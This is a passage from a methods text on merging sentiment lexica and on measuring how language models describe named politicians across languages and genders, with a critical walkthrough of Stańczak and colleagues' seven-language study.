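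Lexica that share a scale can still rate the same word differently. *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (De Bruyne, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2019) gives the example of *alien*, which has a valence of 4.45 in Warriner's ratings and 5.6 in ANEW. Both scales run from 1 to 9, so the word is slightly unpleasant in one list and slightly pleasant in the other. A merging method therefore has to put the labels on a common scale and then reconcile any ratings that still differ.

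Combining lexica can increase coverage substantially. The six English lexica together contained 70% of the words in a collection of film reviews, while no single one contained more than 40%.

### Rescaling and averaging

The simplest method converts every label to a number from -1 to 1 and averages the results. For *peppy* that gives (0.65 + 1)/2, or about 0.83. But the 1 only stands for "positive", so it inflates the scores of mild words. A word that appears only in Hu and Liu's list would score 1, which is higher than VADER's score for *great* (3.1 out of 4, or 0.78).

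Emerson and Declerck (2014), in *SentiMerge*, developed a more careful version for four German lexica. One of these, by Clematide and Klenner, is a hand-made list of 8,714 words. By contrast, SentiSpin has 95,572 words that a program scored in English and that were then translated into German with a dictionary. The scores differ widely. For example, the verb *vergöttern* ("to idolise") has a score of 1.000 in Clematide and Klenner's list, 0.333 in PolarityClues, 0.004 in SentiWS and 0.245 in SentiSpin.

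They first multiply all the scores in each lexicon by a constant. For two lexica with scores u and v, they choose the constants λ and μ that minimize the sum of (λu - μv)² over the shared words. They require that λμ = 1, because otherwise setting both constants to zero would make the sum zero. The solution amounts to dividing each lexicon's scores by their root mean square, the square root of the average squared score. With more than two lexica, they compute this value for each pair and average the results, because only 1,205 words appear in all four lists, while 10,749 appear in at least two.

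The root mean squares ranged from 0.267 for SentiWS to 0.845 for Clematide and Klenner's list. After each score is divided by its lexicon's root mean square, the four scores for *vergöttern* are 1.18, 0.55, 0.01 and 0.44. These are still far apart, so the lexica differ by more than a constant factor.

The second step is a weighted average. Emerson and Declerck assume that each word has a true score and that each lexicon records it with some random error. If x is a lexicon's rescaled score for the word, e is the variance of that lexicon's errors and s is the variance of true scores across the vocabulary, the merged score is

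sum of (x/e) ÷ (1/s + sum of (1/e))

A lexicon with small errors gets a large weight. The term 1/s works like one more lexicon that scores every word 0, so it pulls words with little evidence towards neutral. The variances were estimated from how well the lexica agreed, without any human-labelled data. SentiSpin had the largest error variance (0.609), and the two lists that people had checked most closely had the smallest (0.317 and 0.328). With these values, *vergöttern* gets a merged score of about 0.51.

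The test used words that three people had labelled in 270 German sentences. The merged lexicon had an F-score of 0.757, and a majority vote among the four lexica had 0.679. But Clematide and Klenner's list alone reached 0.743 with less than a tenth of the entries. The merged lexicon found more of the positive and negative words than their list did (a recall of 0.815 against 0.733), but a larger share of its labels were wrong (a precision of 0.708 against 0.754).

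Some of the remaining errors cannot be fixed in any word list. The annotators labelled *Widerstand* ("resistance") positive in some sentences, negative in some and neutral in others. Emerson and Declerck point out that in politics the right label depends on which side the reader supports.

### Putting the labels side by side

Concatenating the lexica avoids having to choose a common scale, because each word keeps all its labels as a row of numbers. With the six English lexica, each row has 16 numbers, of which ten come from VADER, two from SentiWordNet and one from each of the others. To score a text, a program averages each column over the words in the text and passes the 16 averages to a classifier, which has learned from texts with known sentiment how much weight to give each column.

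Keeping the lexica's scores separate loses very little information, but it doesn't produce a combined lexicon. If a language model describes a minister as *brave*, the researcher has 16 numbers for *brave* and no rule for turning them into one. A classifier could learn the rule, but it needs labelled training texts, and weights learned from film reviews may not suit descriptions of politicians.

### SentiVAE

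Hoyle and colleagues introduced SentiVAE, which accepts every kind of label and returns three numbers per word. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses data into a few hidden values, and the decoder learns to rebuild the data from them. SentiVAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each lexicon, and they all share the same hidden values.

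The hidden values for a word are three shares, for positive, negative and neutral, that add up to 1. For *peppy*, they might be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The decoder for Hu and Liu's list turns these shares into a probability that the label is "positive". The decoder for SenticNet turns them into a bell curve over possible scores, and the decoder for VADER turns them into ten sets of probabilities over the nine points of its scale. Training adjusts the networks to make the labels in the lexica likely. Words that occur in several lexica link the scales, because the same shares have to account for *peppy*'s score of 0.65 in one lexicon and its label "positive" in another.

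SentiVAE represents uncertainty about the three shares with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares. The distribution has one parameter for each share. A share's average value is its parameter divided by the total of all three, and a larger total means less uncertainty. Before any lexicon contributes, the parameters are (1, 1, 1), which makes every set of shares equally likely.

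Each lexicon's encoder then takes the word's label and divides one unit of evidence among the three classes. The final parameters are 1 plus the sum of these contributions. In the following invented example, two lexica contain the word and both lean positive:

| | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Lexicon A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 |
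| Lexicon B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Parameters | 2.4 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 5 |
| Mean shares | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 1 |

A researcher who needs one number can subtract the negative share from the positive share, which gives 0.25 here.

Nothing so far forces the first class to mean "positive". Hoyle and colleagues fix the meaning of the classes using words on which the lexica strongly agree. Training pulls each word's result towards a prior distribution that has one parameter per class. For a word with strong agreement, they add the number of lexica that contain it to the parameter of the agreed class. If *superb* is in five lexica that agree it is positive, its parameters change from (1, 1, 1) to (6, 1, 1). Without this step the three classes usually separated anyway, but the merged lexicon did somewhat worse in tests.

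Separate positive, negative and neutral shares can show disagreement between lexica that an average loses. If one lexicon puts its whole unit on positive and another on negative, the parameters are (2, 2, 1) and the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If both lexica rate a word neutral, the parameters are (1, 1, 3) and the shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A plain average is zero in both cases, as is the positive share minus the negative share, so researchers who need to separate disputed words like *radical* from bland ones should keep all three shares.

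The starting values also limit how extreme a word's score can be. With n lexica, the positive share can't exceed (1 + n)/(3 + n), which is 0.5 for a word in one lexicon and 0.78 for a word in six. This caution is sensible within one language but can distort comparisons between languages. Stańczak and colleagues merged six lexica for Spanish and three for Hindi, so a Hindi word's positive share can't exceed 0.67. An equally flattering description could then score lower in Hindi only because there are fewer Hindi lexica. Dropping the starting values and dividing each word's evidence by the number of lexica removes the limit, but then a word found in one lexicon looks as certain as a word found in six.

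### How the methods did on English text

Hoyle and colleagues tested the merged lexicon on nine classification tasks made from six collections of English text. For each text they averaged the values of its words, and then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict the text's sentiment from that average. They tried SentiVAE's output in two forms, the raw parameters and the mean shares. VADER was the best single lexicon on every task. The figures are the percentage of texts classified correctly, and the number after each collection is the number of classes:

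| Task | VADER | Concatenation | SentiVAE parameters | SentiVAE mean shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 2 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Yelp reviews, 5 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Yelp reviews, 3 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 59.4 | 57.5 |
| Tweets, 3 | 38.5 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 46.0 |
| Product reviews, 2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| ACL peer reviews, 5 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| ACL peer reviews, 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
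| ICLR peer reviews, 10 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| ICLR peer reviews, 3 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 87.0 |

SentiVAE's parameters, used as input, outperformed every individual lexicon on eight of the nine tasks when Hoyle and colleagues reduced VADER's nine-point scale to three points. Against VADER's full scale, SentiVAE won on only four tasks.

Combined lexica outperform single ones partly because they have better labels, not only because they cover more words. When Hoyle and colleagues restricted SentiVAE to the words in the General Inquirer, it classified 71.4% of a validation set of film reviews correctly, compared with 59.3% for the General Inquirer's own labels. For VADER's words the difference was only half a point, presumably because VADER already has ten ratings per word, so other lexica add less.

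De Bruyne and colleagues and Stańczak and colleagues both cite the study as showing that SentiVAE beats a straightforward combination, but concatenation won on five of the nine tasks. Three of SentiVAE's four wins also appear to be by only one or two reviews. All the ACL scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a test set of just 15 reviews, so SentiVAE's two wins there were by one review and two reviews. The ICLR scores fit a test set of about 230, where its lead of 0.4 points is a single review. SentiVAE's only substantial win was on the tweets, where it led by 1.6 points. The mean shares, which a researcher would use to score single words, beat concatenation on two tasks, again by one or two reviews each time.

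De Bruyne and colleagues found much the same with emotion lexica. They used the method to merge eight English lists, which cover valence, arousal and dominance as well as categories such as anger and joy, into one lexicon of 30,273 words with eight values each. On 13 collections of text with emotion labels, the merged lexicon did better than concatenation on only four. Adding the merged values to the concatenated ones gave the best result on ten, but most of the differences between methods were not statistically significant. They suggest that merging lists of different emotions can lose some of the emotions. That problem should not arise when every list measures polarity, but concatenation also did well for polarity.

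Stoehr, Cotterell and Schein (2023), in *Sentiment as an Ordinal Latent Variable*, merged the same six English lexica with a different model, which sorts words into five ordered classes. They argue that people can agree that *excellent* is more positive than *great* but not on how much more. On six classification tasks, their lexicon ranked in the middle and never did badly, and neither did a linear combination of the six rescaled lexica, which also ranked in the middle and needs no hidden variables. These results suggest that the method of combining lexica matters less than their coverage. The method may make so little difference because the six lexica correlate strongly with one another, apart from SentiWordNet, which has many neutral entries.

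In all these tests, a classifier learns from labelled texts how to use the scores, so the tests measure how much information about sentiment remains after merging. They don't measure whether the merged score of a particular adjective is right, which matters more for a study of the words around politicians' names.

### Counting the same evidence twice

SentiVAE gives every lexicon one unit of evidence, even when two lexica have the same source. Adding a copy of lexicon A to the worked example under a new name changes the parameters to (3.2, 1.2, 1.6) and raises the positive share from 0.48 to 0.53. The parameters' total also rises from 5 to 6, so the word's sentiment looks more certain even though the copy contains no new ratings.

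Lexica with a common source are harder to spot than exact copies. PolarityClues, one of the four German lexica, was partly built by translating SentiSpin, another of the four. A person then checked the translations and corrected some of them, so the two lists are not identical. The formula that Emerson and Declerck use assumes that the errors in each lexicon are independent, so errors shared by both lists would look like agreement. SentiSpin was still the least reliable source, so the effect may have been small in their case.

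The risk is greater outside English. For Arabic and Russian, Stańczak and colleagues merged one lexicon made for the language with three whose scores come from English. An adjective might be an insult in English and a compliment in Russian. If each of the three English-derived lexica contributes (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the Russian one contributes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the parameters are (2.1, 3.5, 1.4), and the merged lexicon marks the word as negative, with a share of 0.50 against 0.30. If the three English-derived lexica together counted as one source, the parameters would be (1.9, 1.9, 1.2), and the tie would at least flag the word for a Russian speaker to check.

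Lexica with a common origin can share the weight of a single lexicon, so that each of three related lists counts for a third of its usual weight. The same adjustment applies to the extra weight for words on which the lexica agree, because agreement among three lists derived from one source shouldn't count three times. Documentation and shared mistakes help establish how closely two lists are related. If two Spanish lists both give *tipo* ("type") a strongly positive score, they probably both inherited it from a mistranslation of the English adjective *kind*.

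### When to merge and what to publish

Merging makes most sense when the lexica have separate origins and contain different words. If one carefully made lexicon already covers most of the words a model produces, adding larger, noisier lists may help little, as in the German test. Adding lexica can also make results worse. Stańczak and colleagues found that it helped in every language they checked except Hindi, where they dropped BabelSenticNet and UniSent because of poor results.

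The choice of method depends on what the scores are for. Concatenation is the better choice for predicting the sentiment of whole texts when labelled examples exist. It can't be used to score single adjectives, which leaves a rescaled average or SentiVAE. The average is easier to explain and did about as well as SentiVAE in Stoehr and colleagues' tests. SentiVAE is more attractive when several of the lexica are binary, or when the study needs to know which words the lexica disagree about. With either method, a sensible first step is to test the best single lexicon on a few hundred of the words the language model produced, and to use a merged list only if it does better.

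Stoehr and colleagues set a good example by releasing their code and their merged lexicon with a credible interval for each word, a range that probably contains its true class. The intervals are wider for words that few lexica contain and for words on which the lexica disagree. Publishing SentiVAE's three parameters for each word serves a similar purpose, because their total minus 3 is the number of lexica used to score the word. The mean shares alone don't show whether a score is based on two lexica or six.

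Readers also need the original label from every source, the version of each lexicon, any weights or cut-offs, and a note of which lexica descend from the same list. With these they can repeat the analysis, leaving out one lexicon at a time. If a difference between male and female politicians disappears without SenticNet, it may come from a few SenticNet entries, which readers can then look up.

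## Collecting the words a model attaches to a named person

With a lexicon for each language, a researcher can collect words to score. This means choosing the people, finding out how each language spells their names, writing a prompt, deciding how much output to keep, and working out which words describe each person. A poor choice at any of these steps distorts the score.

### Whose names, and in which script

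Stańczak and colleagues wanted as many politicians as possible, so they took names from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They kept people with a recorded gender and a birth date before 2001, which left about four men for every woman. For each language, they entered names as its speakers write them. Angela Merkel, for example, becomes Ангела Меркель in Russian and 安格拉·默克尔 in Chinese.

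A model may associate different words with a name depending on its script. When a name appears in Latin letters in a Hindi prompt, the model may rely mostly on what it learned from English text. Databases can fall back on the English spelling when they lack a local one, so counting the names in the wrong script is useful. Some names in the study's Hindi list may be such fallbacks, since the list has 251,803 names, slightly more than the English one, while Hindi Wikipedia has fewer than 200,000 articles on all subjects.

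Stańczak and colleagues assume that the models saw these names in training, because each politician has a Wikipedia page in at least one of the seven languages. But a model learns little about the Hindi spelling of a name from a French page. When a model hasn't learned a name, the words it produces can only reflect what the name itself suggests, such as gender or nationality.

A shorter list of famous people reduces this problem. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, chose 3,991 people from a database of historical figures. They dropped anyone born before 1850 or dead before 1920, and required a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official languages of the United Nations. They also set a minimum popularity, which was lower for activists and diplomats than for most other occupations. Researchers cannot use such a list to study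 how models describe obscure politicians.

Recognition can also vary between the groups being compared. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that models given only members' names often mentioned the right political group, but for a larger share of members in some groups than in others. If a model recognises most members of one party and few of another, the difference between the parties' scores partly reflects how well known their members are.

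### A blank beside the name

For masked language models, the usual prompt is a sentence with a gap, such as "Obama is ___." This works in English, but Spanish has two verbs for "to be", *ser* for lasting qualities and *estar* for temporary states. "Obama es bueno" means he is a good person, while "Obama está bueno" suggests he is good-looking. Models also tend to fill a gap after *está* with words such as *tired* and *ill*. English *is* allows both kinds of word, so a study that used "is" in English and "está" in Spanish would compare a mix of lasting qualities and temporary states in English with mostly temporary states in Spanish.

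Stańczak and colleagues therefore removed the sentence and gave the model only a name with a blank before or after it, depending on the grammar of the language. English adjectives come before the noun, but *Investigating Cross-Linguistic Adjective Ordering Tendencies with a Latent-Variable Model* (2020) notes that other languages put them before it, after it or on both sides. French has adjectives in both positions, and the position can change the meaning. *Un ancien ministre* is a former minister, but *ancien* after a noun usually means "old" or "ancient".

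Verb position is a further difficulty. According to *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015), a count in a collection of parsed Arabic text found that the subject followed the verb in 70% of cases and preceded it in 30%. A prompt with the blank before an Arabic name fits the more common order but misses verbs that come after the name. Running the prompt with the blank in each position would show whether its placement affects the result.

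A blank holds only one token, the unit in which a model stores text, and models store many words in pieces. BERT, for example, splits *Narendra Modi* into five tokens. A word that the model splits can't fill the blank, however apt it is. Multilingual BERT splits Chinese into single characters, so it could never offer 勇敢 ("brave") or any other two-character adjective. The effect is visible in how many different adjectives Stańczak and colleagues collected for male politicians from two of their models:

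| Language | Adjectives kept per name | Different adjectives, multilingual BERT (cased) | Different adjectives, XLM-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 100 | 199 | 694 |
| Chinese | 100 | 53 | 319 |
| English | 20 | 714 | 941 |
| French | 100 | 356 | 666 |
| Hindi | 100 | 85 | 183 |
| Russian | 100 | 206 | 479 |
| Spanish | 100 | 485 | 1,031 |

They kept fewer words per name in English because they expected its vocabulary to be more varied and wanted vocabularies of similar size across languages. In Chinese and Hindi, multilingual BERT had fewer adjectives than the 100 they would keep. Every politician could then get nearly the same list, so a word's presence on it would tell a researcher almost nothing about the person. In such cases the information is in the words' probabilities, so a researcher should weight the words by them.

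### Filtering the words and removing grammatical gender

A model fills the blank with whatever is likely there, including articles, punctuation and other names. Stańczak and colleagues kept only adjectives and verbs, which earlier work had found to carry sentiment about a name. Ordinary part-of-speech taggers rely on the rest of the sentence, and the model had returned single words, so they kept a word if one of the Universal Dependencies treebanks (collections of sentences with grammatical labels) marked it as an adjective or a verb.

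This filter lets through some words that are not usually adjectives. The English adjectives most strongly associated with female politicians include *women*, *couple* and *agriculture*, and those associated with male politicians include *out*. Presumably some treebank marks each of these as an adjective at least once. A stricter rule would keep a word only if the treebanks mark it as an adjective most of the time, and a speaker of the language could check the few hundred words that remain.

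The remaining words need lemmatising, so that feminine forms such as the French *belle* don't show up as associated with women. This applies to adjectives in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and also to past-tense verbs in Russian, where "he said" is *сказал* and "she said" is *сказала*. Lemmatising can fail. The Spanish words most associated with women in the study include *fundadora* ("founder"), *amiga* ("friend") and *protegida* ("protected"), all in the feminine, so part of the association is just grammar. Searching the final list for words with feminine endings and merging each with its masculine form by hand would catch most of these.

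### Asking a chat model

Researchers can ask a chat model an open question. Buyl and colleagues gave 19 models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the person's name, in each of the six languages. The wording resembles an ordinary request for information and gives no hint that anyone will examine the answer for opinions. The researchers then compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary to check that the model had described the right person, since a question about George Bush, for example, could produce a description of either president.

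More pointed questions give clearer answers but also supply some of the words in them. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked "Which candidate is most [trait]?", with traits such as *decisive*, *controversial* and *trustworthy*. This shows how strongly a model links each trait to each candidate, but it doesn't suit lexicon scoring because the researcher has already chosen the adjectives. *One world, one opinion?* (2024) had models name people in various professions and found that the average polarity of the answers varied a lot with the adjective in the question. A prompt for lexicon scoring should therefore contain no strongly positive or negative words.

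Asking a model for ten adjectives that describe the person is a compromise between the open question and a masked model's list. The answer is easy to score, and every word is about the person. But the request makes the model evaluate someone it might otherwise have described neutrally, so the scores don't measure the tone of its ordinary answers.

Chat models usually choose words partly at random, so one answer per prompt is too few, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not fully independent evidence. In the election study, the researchers queried models daily and found the answers highly correlated and sometimes identical. They avoided treating the answers as separate samples because that would have made the error bars too small. Several rewordings of a prompt are more informative than many repetitions of one wording, and the natural unit for a significance test is the person rather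 than the answer.

### Which words are about the person

The researcher must then pick out the words in each answer that describe the person. Suppose a model writes this about an invented minister: "Lena Orvik is a determined minister. In May she condemned the massacre and dismissed a corrupt general." A lexicon might give these values:

| Word | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| *determined* | +0.5 | Orvik |
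| *condemned* | -0.6 | something Orvik did |
| *massacre* | -0.9 | an event |
| *dismissed* | -0.4 | something Orvik did |
| *corrupt* | -0.8 | the general |

The average of all five is -0.44, although the text is fairly complimentary to Orvik. Most of the negative total comes from the massacre and the general.

A dependency parser can separate these words by linking each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labeling the link. In "Orvik condemned the massacre", it marks *Orvik* as the subject of *condemned* and *massacre* as the object. In "a corrupt general", it marks *corrupt* as a modifier of *general*. The researcher then keeps adjectives that modify the person and verbs that have the person as subject or object. *The blame game* (2023), a study of how social media posts assign blame, uses the same two kinds of link to score people.

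A program that collects only the adjectives modifying a person's name can miss other descriptions of that person. In "Orvik, a determined minister", the adjective modifies *minister*, so the program has to follow a second link from *minister* to *Orvik*. In "Orvik is determined", the Universal Dependencies scheme makes *Orvik* the subject of *determined*, so the program also needs a rule for subjects. To collect words attached to *she*, it needs coreference resolution to work out that *she* is Orvik. All of these steps are less accurate in languages with less training data, and Spanish and Arabic often leave out the pronoun.

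If we count only the words linked to Orvik, we are left with *determined*, *condemned* and *dismissed*, which average -0.17. This score is more accurate but still negative, because the lexicon records how unpleasant the word *condemn* is and not who looks bad when someone condemns a massacre.

### Connotation frames

In 2016, Rashkin, Singh and Choi introduced connotation frames, which give a verb separate scores for what it implies about its subject and its object. Sap and colleagues added scores for power and agency in 2017. Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, use the example "The firefighter rescued the boy". *Rescued* implies that the writer feels positively about the firefighter and neutrally about the boy, that the firefighter has more power than the boy, and that the firefighter has high agency, meaning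 that he is active and in control.

If the frames rate *condemn* and *dismiss* as neutral towards their subjects, Orvik's three words score +0.5, 0 and 0, which average +0.17. The negative scores go to the massacre and the general instead.

Human-rated frames existed only for English until Park and colleagues collected ratings for 300 frequent verbs in each of English, Spanish and Russian. Three people rated each verb in three newspaper contexts. Raters agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.22 in English, 0.26 in Spanish and 0.31 in Russian. Most disagreements were between neutral and non-neutral ratings. Pairs of raters agreed 92.5% of the time when only opposite ratings counted as disagreements.

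One score per verb also loses information, since "the boy deserves a reward" and "the boy deserves a punishment" imply different things about the boy. Park and colleagues averaged each verb's ratings over its contexts. For sentiment towards the subject, the label from the average differed from the label in context about 18% of the time in English and Russian, and 30% in Spanish. *Condemn* probably has the same problem, because condemning a massacre and condemning a peace plan reflect differently on the speaker.

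Translating English frames loses more. For verbs with an accurate translation, English scores differed from Spanish speakers' ratings 35% of the time for sentiment towards the subject and 51% for power. For Russian, the figures were 22% and 38%. Translation preserves sentiment better than power, and comparing the two sets of figures suggests that most of the loss in sentiment comes from ignoring context.

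Park and colleagues then trained a classifier on their ratings to score any verb in context, and applied it to the Wikipedia biographies of 1,340 LGBT people. They also scored biographies of similar people who were not LGBT, matched by shared Wikipedia categories. Without this comparison, a lower score in Russian could mean only that Russian verbs tend to score lower. LGBT people scored higher than the matched people on sentiment, power and agency in English, and lower on all three in Russian. They also scored lower on all three in Spanish, but only the difference in agency was significant.

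Part of the gap came from which facts each article included. The Russian article about the activist Cleve Jones describes threats and an attack on him, which the English article omits. The method also misses indirect criticism. The English article about the novelist Hugh Walpole reports that a malicious caricature damaged his reputation, but the classifier gave this sentence no score because its subject is *reputation*, not Walpole. The classifier's average F-score was only about 50 out of 100, and Park and colleagues recommend using it to find articles that people should read, not to draw conclusions automatically.

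Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, translated 16,058 articles about battles from 20 language editions of Wikipedia into English and scored them with Riveter, a program that finds subjects, verbs and objects and looks the verbs up in English frames. They translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that every text had gone through translation. Native speakers of English, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese also judged 50 of the extracted subject-verb-object triples in each language. Agreement on power and agency didn't differ significantly between languages, but sentiment, which matters most for studying how favourably a model describes people, was less consistent.

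Frames score only the verbs in their list, and many people in a text appear with few of those verbs. When Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov tested people's power scores in *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), they left out anyone who occurred with fewer than three verbs from the existing lexica. A similar minimum makes sense for a model's answers. The study's human raters also found it hard to rank people by the articles alone, without using what they already knew, so human checks work better when the text hides the name.

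A language model can replace the parser. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) used one to list the politicians in each speech, find the passages about them, and judge the speaker's sentiment towards the politicians themselves, not their circumstances. A separate step matched titles and spelling variants to the right party. The results were better on the original text than on translations, even for Hungarian. However, a model's judgement is less transparent than a lexicon score. One way to restore transparency is to have the model only copy out the words that describe the person, then check that those words occur in the text and score them with the lexicon.

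### When the name itself distorts the score

Some names are also words in the lexicon. *Grace* and *hope* are positive in most English lists, and *trump* is positive in Hu and Liu's list. An answer about a person often repeats their name, so the error adds up. Suppose the score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the sum of the two. An answer with 6 positive and 14 negative words then scores -0.40. Ten mentions of Trump raise the positive count to 16, and the score becomes 2/30, or +0.07.

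Capital letters help to identify names in English, Spanish, French and Russian, but Arabic, Hindi and Chinese have none, so names can more easily be mistaken for sentiment words. Many Arabic names are ordinary adjectives, such as *Karim* ("generous") and *Jamil* ("beautiful"), and the given name of the Chinese premier Li Qiang (李强) is 强, "strong". Every form of the person's name should therefore be removed after parsing and before the lexicon lookup. Party names should be removed too, since *Law and Justice* would otherwise make any description of a member of that Polish party more positive.

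When the model fills in a single blank, the person's name isn't part of the scored text, but the model can fill the blank with another name. In the politicians study, *Bella* was among the English words most associated with women, and it may be the first name rather than the Italian for "beautiful".

German writers can also build an opinion into the name, as in *Chaos-Johnson*. Eichel, Deeg and colleagues (2024), in *Willkommens-Merkel, Chaos-Johnson, and Tore-Klose*, studied 321 such compounds, most of them for politicians. A program that searches for *Johnson* may skip *Chaos-Johnson*, and no lexicon lists it. Splitting the compound at the hyphen finds *Chaos*, but the first word's valence can differ from that of the words around the compound. *Willkommen* ("welcome") has a valence of 7.9 out of 10 in a German lexicon, while the words around *Willkommens-Merkel* average 4.42. They include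 the German for *deportation* and *devastating*, which suggests that people use the compound ironically. Conversely, *Enteignung* ("expropriation") scores 1.51, but the words around *Enteignungs-Kühnert*, for the politician Kevin Kühnert, average 4.9.

Eichel and colleagues found compounds in 9,145 tweets but in only 170 of about 27 million news sentences, so they are probably rare in a chat model's encyclopaedic answers and more of a concern when a model writes social media posts. Speakers of the language should score the common ones as whole words.

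Models can also associate a name with a famous person who has it. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, tested this on models of the time. Given only *Donald*, the largest version of GPT-2 predicted *Trump* as the next word with a probability of 71%. The probability was 99% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald", and still 34% after text that introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. They also generated 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and of the same phrase with other common names. The average negative-sentiment score was 0.546 for Donald and 0.331 across all names, a gap of nearly three standard deviations. *Virginia* and *Irma* also had distinctive continuations, probably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a hurricane.

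The associations depended on the model's training data. GPT-2, trained on web pages, was much better at completing the names of people in the news, while a model trained on Wikipedia was better at historical figures. Current models cover far more people, and full names reduce confusion about who is meant, but recent work still finds that a name alone can shift a model's judgement.

### Invented and swapped names

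Running the same prompt with a different name measures how much the name contributes. Shwartz and colleagues did this with short passages about two people, each followed by a question whose answer was one of them. Swapping the two names should swap the answer. One model's choice changed in 9.8% of all swaps, but in 34.6% of those that involved *Hillary*.

A stronger control uses invented people. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) tested how models rate sentences about politicians. They used GPT-4 to create a fictional counterpart for each of 1,319 real politicians, matched on gender, birth year and country. They wrote a male and a female version of each sentence and excluded sentences that a new name would make false, such as one that mentions "US President Donald Trump". The differences between political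 camps largely disappeared with the invented names, so most of the differences came from what the models associated with the real politicians.

Sentences with invented women's names still had an average sentiment of +0.03, against -0.01 for men's, and models rated Russian and other non-Western names lower. Without these controls, models would seem to treat a party with many women or many Russian names differently because of its politics.

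The control with invented names is easy to run on a masked model, which can fill in a blank next to any name. Asking a chat model "Tell me about Lena Orvik" fails when the name is invented, because the model will either not recognise it or make up a biography. The researcher can instead supply the facts in the prompt. It might ask for a short profile of a finance minister who raised the fuel tax and survived a vote of no confidence, first with the real minister's name and then with 50 invented names of the same gender and country.

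Suppose the real minister's profile scores +0.10, while profiles with the same facts but invented names average +0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The real name then lowers the score by 0.15, or three standard deviations. If the invented names averaged +0.11 instead, the real minister's score would reflect the facts and the model's usual politeness, and the name would have little effect.

Using 50 names matters because any single invented name has its own associations. An invented *Donald Hayes* may show some of the effect that Shwartz and colleagues found, and a name made up by a language model may belong to a real person. Elbouanani and colleagues recommend checking that the control names aren't politically charged. Searching for each full name takes a few seconds and will find most of the names that belong to real people.

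## A full study worked through: politicians in seven languages

Stańczak and colleagues followed all the steps described so far. They asked whether language models attach different words to male and female politicians, and whether the words for one gender are more favourable. They posted a preprint in 2021 and published the study in *PLOS ONE* in November 2023. They tested BERT-generation models, the largest with 570 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results are weak evidence about current chat models. The method is still useful, and the published tables are detailed enough for a reader to check the conclusions, some of which need correcting.

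### The politicians and the models

The English list contains 206,493 men and 44,703 women. The French list, the longest, has 233,598 men and 53,437 women. Every list has between 4.4 and 4.6 men for each woman.

Wikidata has 12 gender labels. Stańczak and colleagues left out two of them, *male organism* and *female organism*, because they belong to animals that ran for election. They put everyone who was neither male nor female into a category called "non-binary", which has at most 67 people. According to the counts reprinted with the study in Stańczak's doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2023), 55 of the 67 are transgender women and only four have the Wikidata label *non-binary*, so the category's name fits few of them. The group was too small for the sentiment analysis, which compares only men and women.

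The researchers queried six multilingual models (two versions of multilingual BERT and two sizes each of XLM and XLM-RoBERTa) and 11 English-only models. For adjectives, they put the blank after the name in Arabic, French and Spanish and before it in Chinese, English, Hindi and Russian. Besides the adjectives, they kept 20 verbs per name. Each name contributes the same number of words, so a politician's rank does not affect their weight in the results.

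### Which words go with which gender

The simplest measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. For a word w and a gender g, it is

PMI(w, g) = ln( p(w | g) / p(w) )

where p(w | g) is the word's share of all the words attached to that gender and p(w) is its share of all the words.

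Suppose a model attaches 10,000 words to women and 40,000 to men, and *elegant* occurs 60 times for women and 20 times for men. Its share of the words is 0.006 for women, 0.0005 for men and 80/50,000 = 0.0016 overall. The PMI is ln(0.006/0.0016) = +1.32 for women and ln(0.0005/0.0016) = -1.16 for men. A PMI of zero means the word is as common for that gender as it is overall. The difference between the two values, 2.48, is the natural logarithm of 12, because *elegant* is 12 times as common among the words for women.

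In the English-only models, the adjectives with the largest differences include *blonde* (1.7 for women, -2.2 for men), *fragile*, *beautiful*, *divorced* and *pregnant* for women. For men, they include *bolshevik* and *capitalist* (-3.4 for women, 0.2 for men). Stańczak and colleagues conclude that the words for women often concern weakness or appearance, while the words for men tend to concern political beliefs.

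*Capitalist* and *blonde* are about equally skewed by gender, although their PMI values are 0.2 and 1.7. *Blonde* is about 49 times as common for women as for men, and *capitalist* about 37 times as common for men as for women. The values differ because PMI compares each gender with the overall average, and men make up 82% of the English list, so the average mostly reflects men. A word that the models used only for men could not have a PMI above ln(1/0.82), or 0.20. The limit for women is 1.73.

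This matters for one of the study's main conclusions, that the models also use men's words for women but rarely use women's words for men. The researchers infer this partly from the low scores of the men's words. Some of that difference comes from having so many more men. Drawing equal numbers of men and women, or reporting the ratio between the two genders, would remove that part.

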